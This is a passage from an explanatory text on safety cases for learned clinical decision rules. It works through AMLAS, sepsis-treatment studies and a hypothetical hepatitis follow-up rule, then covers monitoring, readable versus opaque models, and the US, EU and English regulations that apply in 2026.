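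Too many warnings can also wear doctors down, a problem known as alert fatigue. At the threshold that Wong and colleagues examined in Michigan, about seven of every eight patients flagged by the second version of Epic's model did not have sepsis. A readable rule with the same precision and coverage would interrupt staff just as often. In the AI Consult study, the clinicians who left the most red warnings unresolved did worse again towards the end, and the researchers suspected that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

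The neck trial limited interruptions by putting the rule on a form that doctors had to complete only when they requested imaging. Even so, doctors left the rule section blank for 14% of the patients they sent for neck imaging, and the radiology technicians, who were supposed to refuse incomplete forms, were not always comfortable turning doctors away.

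## Building a safety case for a learned rule

Engineers who build railways, nuclear plants and military equipment routinely write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) notes that safety cases are mandatory in those industries in Britain, and that standards in the English health service require them for health software. A hospital can also write a safety case for a learned rule.

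### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false and that specifies both a use and a harm, such as "Patients sent home from this department under this rule are no more likely to die within a month than they would be under current practice." "The rule is 90% accurate" is not enough, because it specifies neither. The next step is to describe the setting, including which patients the rule is for, who applies it and what happens afterwards.

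The team then lists the hazards, which are situations that could harm a patient if uncontrolled. It divides the argument's main claim into smaller ones until a test result, a count or a document can support each one directly. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then find the weakest claim and ask for better evidence.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), at the University of York, adapted this method to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages.

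| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Works out how the model's errors could contribute to harm |
| Safety requirements | Turns each of those errors into a requirement that someone can test |
| Data management | Specifies what the data must contain, then collects and checks them |
| Model learning | Builds the model and records the reasons for each choice |
| Verification | Tests every requirement on data that the developers have not seen |
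| Deployment | Tests the model in its real workflow and monitors it in use |

The AMLAS verification stage is stricter than the tests in most papers on rule learning. Developers have their own test data, but they do not see the separate verification data, and the people who collect those data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. A random fifth of the records, held out from the same table as the training data, is ordinary test data. It contains few difficult cases, and the people who built the model usually run the test themselves.

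AMLAS also requires the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but a team can write such a requirement badly. One example in the AMLAS guidance, for a model of life expectancy in liver failure, requires patients with bilirubin from 5.13 to 32.49 but gives no unit. If the unit is micromoles per litre, the range runs from normal to slightly raised, so data with no severely jaundiced patients would pass. A liver specialist would notice that at once, which is a good reason to include clinicians from the start, as NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* advises. The same document warns that a high-performing model can still be unsafe, because it can do well on typical patients and fail on rare forms of a disease.

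### Two attempts in sepsis treatment

Jia and colleagues built a partial safety case for a neural network that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The network had learned from intensive-care records which doses tended to lead to survival. The network is opaque, but the method for building a safety case is the same for a rule.

Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through the treatment process using the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. They identified the hazards of a patient getting no vasopressor (omission) and a patient getting one unnecessarily (commission). They examined one hazard in detail, a sudden large change in dose, which can cause a stroke or a heart attack. They listed 19 possible causes, only five of which concerned the design and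 training of the network. The others included a kinked drip line, another patient's test results and a value in the wrong unit.

The researchers then counted how often the hazard would arise among 2,160 test patients. Doctors had made a sudden large change in dose for 3% of the patients, while the network recommended one for 35%. Giving the network the previous dose change as an extra input and penalising big jumps during training reduced its rate to 8%.

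That is a real improvement, and nobody would have looked for the fault without the hazard analysis, because the usual performance measures do not track sudden dose changes. But the requirement was that these changes should be "close to clinician practice", with no numerical limit, which made it hard to fail. The researchers decided that 8% met it, although that is nearly three times the doctors' rate. Their evidence on interpretability was also irrelevant. They trained a second model to show which findings influenced whether the network recommended any vasopressor at all, and this cannot show whether it recommends a safe amount.

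Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a similar system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. With expert clinicians, they defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressor and almost no fluid. Doctors had made one of the four at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. After retraining with a penalty for such decisions, the system recommended them at 18,929 points, 12% fewer than the doctors. These counts come from the training data, so the reduction could be smaller for new patients.

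Festor and colleagues defined each of the four dangerous decisions as a combination of conditions, so a hospital could run them as ordinary if-then checks on the system's output. These checks would catch all 18,929 such recommendations without relying on retraining to remove them. They should alert a doctor rather than block the dose, because some of the decisions may have been right. For example, a patient with a brain haemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure. The researchers call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and they did not test the system in a hospital.

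### A claim for the hepatitis rule

Suppose a liver clinic wants to use the strictest version (w = 10) of Hong and Chen's hepatitis rule to decide which patients need fewer appointments. Hong and Chen built the rule to compare algorithms and never proposed it for a clinic, so the gaps described here are not faults in their study. The clinic's main claim might be that adults with hepatitis whom the rule covers can attend every six months instead of every three without a meaningful rise in deaths within a year.

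The clinic would need to support six smaller claims. The 99% and 5% are examples, and clinicians and patients would have to agree on the real figures.

| Part of the case | Claim |
|---|---|
| Data | The records describe patients and treatments like the clinic's, with deaths counted at one year |
| Precision | At least 99% of covered patients survive the year |
| Missed deaths | The rule covers at most 5% of the patients who die within the year, and fewer appointments do not themselves cause deaths |
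| Uncovered patients | Everyone else, including anyone with a missing result, stays on the three-month schedule |
| Clinician use | Staff apply the rule correctly and still bring patients back early when they are worried |
| Monitoring | The clinic can detect a fault in time and withdraw the rule |

To illustrate how to trace hazards to conditions, we assume that the rule requires albumin of at least 3.3 grams per decilitre and bilirubin of no more than 2 milligrams per decilitre. Low albumin and high bilirubin are signs of a failing liver. The guidewords from the sepsis study suggest these hazards.

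| Guideword | Hazard | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody applies the rule to a patient | The patient keeps the current schedule, so little harm follows |
| Commission | Staff apply the rule to someone it was not meant for, such as a patient with liver cancer | Print the exclusions beside the rule |
| Early | The blood test comes before the illness has reached its worst | Require two results several weeks apart |
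| Late | The result is a year old and the patient has since got worse | Reject results older than a set limit |
| Incorrect | A patient who is going to die meets both conditions | Set a minimum precision and give patients a quick way back to the clinic |

Units are another hazard, which a reader can spot from the rule's conditions alone. English laboratories usually report albumin in grams per litre and bilirubin in micromoles per litre. If a programmer copied the rule unchanged into an English hospital's computer, it would cover almost nobody, because a bilirubin of 2 micromoles per litre is exceptionally low. That failure is harmless, but correcting only the bilirubin condition would be dangerous. The rule would then depend on bilirubin alone, because every patient would pass the albumin condition. Even a dangerously low albumin of 20 grams per litre would be entered as 20, well above the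 rule's threshold of 3.3.

### What the published figures support

The safety case fails because its data can't support a claim about survival at one year. The table is over 40 years old, comes from an unknown hospital and sets no time limit on the outcome. Hawkins and colleagues would let a team use American records for a British system if the team explained how patients, policies and equipment differ and why the differences don't matter, but nobody can explain that for a table of unknown origin.

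The remaining figures would be too weak even if the data were suitable. The rule was right about all nine test patients it covered, which is compatible with a true precision as low as 66%. To show a precision of at least 99% with the same kind of interval, the clinic would need 368 covered patients, and all of them would have to survive. The rule covered 9 of the 16 test patients. At that rate, the clinic would have to follow about 650 people to get 368 covered patients.

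The evidence on missed deaths is weaker still. The test data included two patients who died, and the rule covered neither of them. By the same calculation, it could cover as many as 84% of the patients who die. To bring that upper limit down to 5%, the clinic would need records of 72 patients who died, with the rule covering none of them. If 16% of patients die, as in Hong and Chen's version of the table, that takes about 440 patients in total. If modern treatment has cut deaths to 2%, it takes about 3,600. Better treatment makes the rule safer by leaving fewer patients at risk, but it also makes it much harder to check that the rule rarely covers patients who die.

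To find out whether fewer appointments are safe, the clinic has to compare the two schedules directly, ideally by randomly assigning patients the rule covers to one or the other. More records of the same kind would not settle the question, because the patients in the table survived with the follow-up they were getting. Regular appointments may have kept some of them alive, just as prompt intensive care protected the pneumonia patients with asthma.

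The claim about uncovered patients is much better supported, because it depends on the clinic's decision rather than the rule's accuracy. The clinic would see these patients as often as before, so the rule could not make their scheduled care worse. All 13 patients who died were in this group.

Missing results need separate handling, because Hong and Chen's rule has only been applied to complete records. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a COVID-19 monitoring system that is a useful model. Its rules, which clinicians wrote by hand, mark patients as red for high risk or green for low risk. Patients start on amber, and those with incomplete data become "uncertain". Nurses then confirm or override each result. A liver clinic could show "not assessed: albumin missing" instead of leaving a blank.

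No figures exist on how clinicians would use the hepatitis rule. The clinic needs some, because in the Ottawa ankle trial doctors had misapplied a simple rule in most of the cases where they missed a fracture. In the sepsis process that Jia and colleagues designed, the doctor chooses a dose, sees the network's recommendation, then makes a final decision. Before showing doctors the rule's result, the liver clinic could likewise ask them to write down when they want to see the patient. It could then count how often the rule changed a doctor's mind and check whether those patients did well.

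### Monitoring after release

AMLAS requires a team to keep checking, for as long as the model is in use, that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. Suppose the rule covers 100 patients a year, and the clinic will suspend it if four of them die within a year. If the true death rate is 1%, the clinic will have a false alarm in about 2% of years. If the rate has risen to 5%, the clinic will detect the rise in about 74% of years. With a threshold below four deaths, the clinic would detect a rise more often but also have more false alarms. With any threshold, it can detect a rise only after patients have died.

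The clinic therefore needs earlier warning of problems than deaths provide. The simplest measure is coverage. If the rule normally covers 59 in 100 patients and suddenly covers 75, the patients, the laboratory or the software has probably changed, and staff can investigate the same week. Emergency admissions among covered patients would also give earlier warning. The clinic should still review every death individually, because a single patient with a misread albumin result is enough to reveal a unit error.

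NHS Digital recommends that the maker and the hospital agree in advance who monitors the model, who may change it and what happens if it fails. Makers are rarely on site, and hospital staff may not know which changes matter to the model. For the hepatitis rule, the laboratory would have to tell the clinic before replacing its albumin test, and the clinic would need a named person with authority to return everyone to the three-month schedule.

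### Where being able to read the rule helps

The rule has only two conditions, so a person can check all of it by hand. Each result can meet the cut-off, fail to meet it or be missing, which makes nine combinations, and only one of them should lead to fewer appointments. A nurse and a programmer could test all nine on the clinic's computer in a few minutes. The test would show whether the software carries out the rule as written, but not whether the rule is a good one.

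Reading the rule also shows what a change to it will do. Suppose the clinic raises the minimum albumin from 3.3 to 3.5. A stricter condition can only remove patients from the covered group, so the clinic knows without checking any data that the change will not put anyone else on the longer schedule. The patients affected are those with albumin from 3.3 up to 3.5, so the clinic can list them and see what happened to them. The clinic would still have to recalculate the rule's precision, which could fall if most of the removed patients would have survived.

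With an opaque predictor, a reviewer cannot usually see such things in advance. Retraining a neural network to correct one fault can alter its output for any patient, so the team has to repeat every test. Hawkins and colleagues observe that developers often struggle to see how to change a learned model to fix a problem found in testing. In the sepsis study, the team had to redesign and retrain the network, and it still made some dangerous recommendations. A programmer who finds the albumin error in the rule can fix it by converting one number.

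Under AMLAS, a team may include readability as a safety requirement only after linking it to a safety outcome. Calling the model interpretable would therefore add nothing to the clinic's safety case, but reporting that two people have checked all nine combinations, including missing results, would directly support the claim about uncovered patients.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), also from York, recommends a readable model when it performs about as well as an opaque one. As an example, the researchers used post-hoc explanations in the safety argument for a system that advises on taking patients off a ventilator. They concluded that explanations are useful evidence but not enough to establish safety, and that a clinical trial will often be necessary.

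### What an opaque predictor needs instead

To establish the same precision, the clinic would need 368 covered patients without a death whether it used a rule or an opaque predictor. The opaque predictor needs extra evidence to detect faults that a reader could have found in a rule. If a fault affects one patient in 200, a test needs about 600 patients for a 95% chance of including even one affected patient. One wrong prediction among 600 would look like ordinary error, so exposing the fault as a pattern would take a test many times larger.

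The team can reduce this burden by proving particular facts about the model. Hawkins and colleagues cite researchers who used a logic solver to prove that a neural network for avoiding collisions between drones never gives inconsistent alerts in certain regions. A hospital might similarly try to prove that lowering a patient's albumin never reduces the predicted risk of death. Such a proof can be as strong as anything a reader could establish, but somebody has to think of the property first. The researchers in the pneumonia project found the asthma rule without planning to look for it.

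The team could also put simple checks around the predictor to reject impossible values, missing results and patients outside the intended group. Before anyone acts on the predictor's output, the team should run it silently for a period so that staff can compare the output with what happens. After release, the team would have to monitor the predictor more closely and include results for separate groups of patients, since nobody can tell from the model which groups a fault might affect.

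The best argument that evidence from a randomised trial can be enough is that the trial directly tests what the clinic wants to know, whether patients do as well with the model as without it. It tests the data, the model, the software and the doctors' behaviour together, and a harmful fault adds to the deaths recorded, even if nobody could have identified it beforehand. Reading a rule tests only the rule, and readers can miss faults, as they did with chest pain in the heart-disease table.

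Opaque systems have passed such trials. In three that Jia and colleagues cite, a machine-learning tool for predicting severe sepsis shortened hospital stays and reduced deaths, a deep-learning system helped doctors find more precancerous growths during colonoscopy, and a third tool helped anaesthetists reduce periods of low blood pressure. If a hospital refused a system with results like these because nobody could follow its calculation, its patients would lose those benefits.

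*The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), about a deep-learning tool for sepsis, argues that the case for explainability assumes clinicians have the technical skill to question and correct a model, which many lack. The hospital that introduced the tool involved front-line staff throughout, had outside partners check it for bias, and evaluated its effect on care. A survey, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), similarly argues that a model can meet its other requirements without being explainable, and that the benefits of explainability still need to be proved in practice.

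This argument is right about a fixed model in the setting where the trial took place, but the trial must be large. If 1% of covered patients die each year under either schedule, it needs about 1,550 patients in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 2%. Even a trial of that size would almost certainly miss a fault that doubled the risk for one patient in 200, because the fault would add so few deaths. And when the maker retrains the model, the version in use is no longer the one the trial tested.

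A readable rule would need the same trial as an opaque predictor to show that six-month appointments are safe. But reading the rule gives the clinic a chance to remove some faults before enrolling anyone, and a way to tell which later changes are minor. An opaque predictor would have to be clearly more accurate to justify the extra testing and monitoring.

### The rules in December 2026

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January, describes which software qualifies. The software must support a health professional and enable that person to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. If the software fails this or any of the law's other tests, the FDA regulates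 it as a device, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

The test does not name any type of model, and Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA judges rules engines, statistical models and generative AI by the same standard. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling state in plain language the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An opaque predictor with good documentation might therefore qualify, but a two-condition rule has an advantage because the basis of its recommendation fits on one line.

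Readability is not always sufficient. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doubts whether a professional can independently review a recommendation when the decision is time-critical, but has not defined "time-critical". A rule for suspected heart attacks could fail for this reason, however short it was. The hepatitis rule probably would not, because a doctor has days to decide on the next appointment. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* adds that the new guidance makes it clearer that exempt software may give a single recommendation, which is what a rule gives, instead of a list of options.

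If the hepatitis software qualified for the exemption, its maker would not have to submit the evidence of precision that the agency might require for a device. A doctor could review the basis of the recommendation and still not know that it rests on nine test patients. The hospital's own safety case may be the only thorough check on an exempt rule.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, which is true of most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and known risks. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, disregard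 its output and stop it.

Neither article requires a model that a person can follow by hand. "Transparent" in the Act mostly concerns information for the user, which a maker of boosted trees could supply through instructions, training and a well-designed display. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for a list of uses that includes emergency triage, not for medical devices in general. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that applies the clinicians' COVID-19 rules would therefore probably fall outside the Act, while one that applies a rule learned from records might fall inside it, even if the two rules looked alike.

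As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028, and the following month it proposed leaving most of the duties for medical devices to device-specific rules. Under either date, the duties do not yet apply in December 2026, though the EU's existing medical device regulations already apply. Makers should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date.

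England has two clinical safety standards for health software. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that DCB0129 is for manufacturers and DCB0160 is for the organisations that use the software. A hospital can ask the manufacturer for its safety documents and should receive them. Both standards are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to NHS Digital's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements*. A hospital that learned a rule from its own records and programmed it into its own system would probably have to meet both.

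These standards come closest to the method described here because they require a safety case, but they too favour neither readable nor opaque models. Jia and colleagues object that the standards assume conventional software development, in which a programmer writes down what the system should do. Once the search has produced a two-condition rule, the rule fits that assumption fairly well, because a tester can compare the software with the printed rule. The standards fit the search itself less well, and the hepatitis rule's main weaknesses arose during the search.

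MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), published in June by Britain's medical device regulator, draws on seven case studies and recommends changes to the rules for AI medical devices, though it is not formal guidance. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has prepared guidance on applying its medical device risk-management standard to machine learning.

The American exemption, the AI Act and the English standards all apply to software. A clinic that printed the hepatitis rule on a pocket card would probably fall outside all three, but a patient whom the rule wrongly moved to six-month appointments would be in just as much danger.
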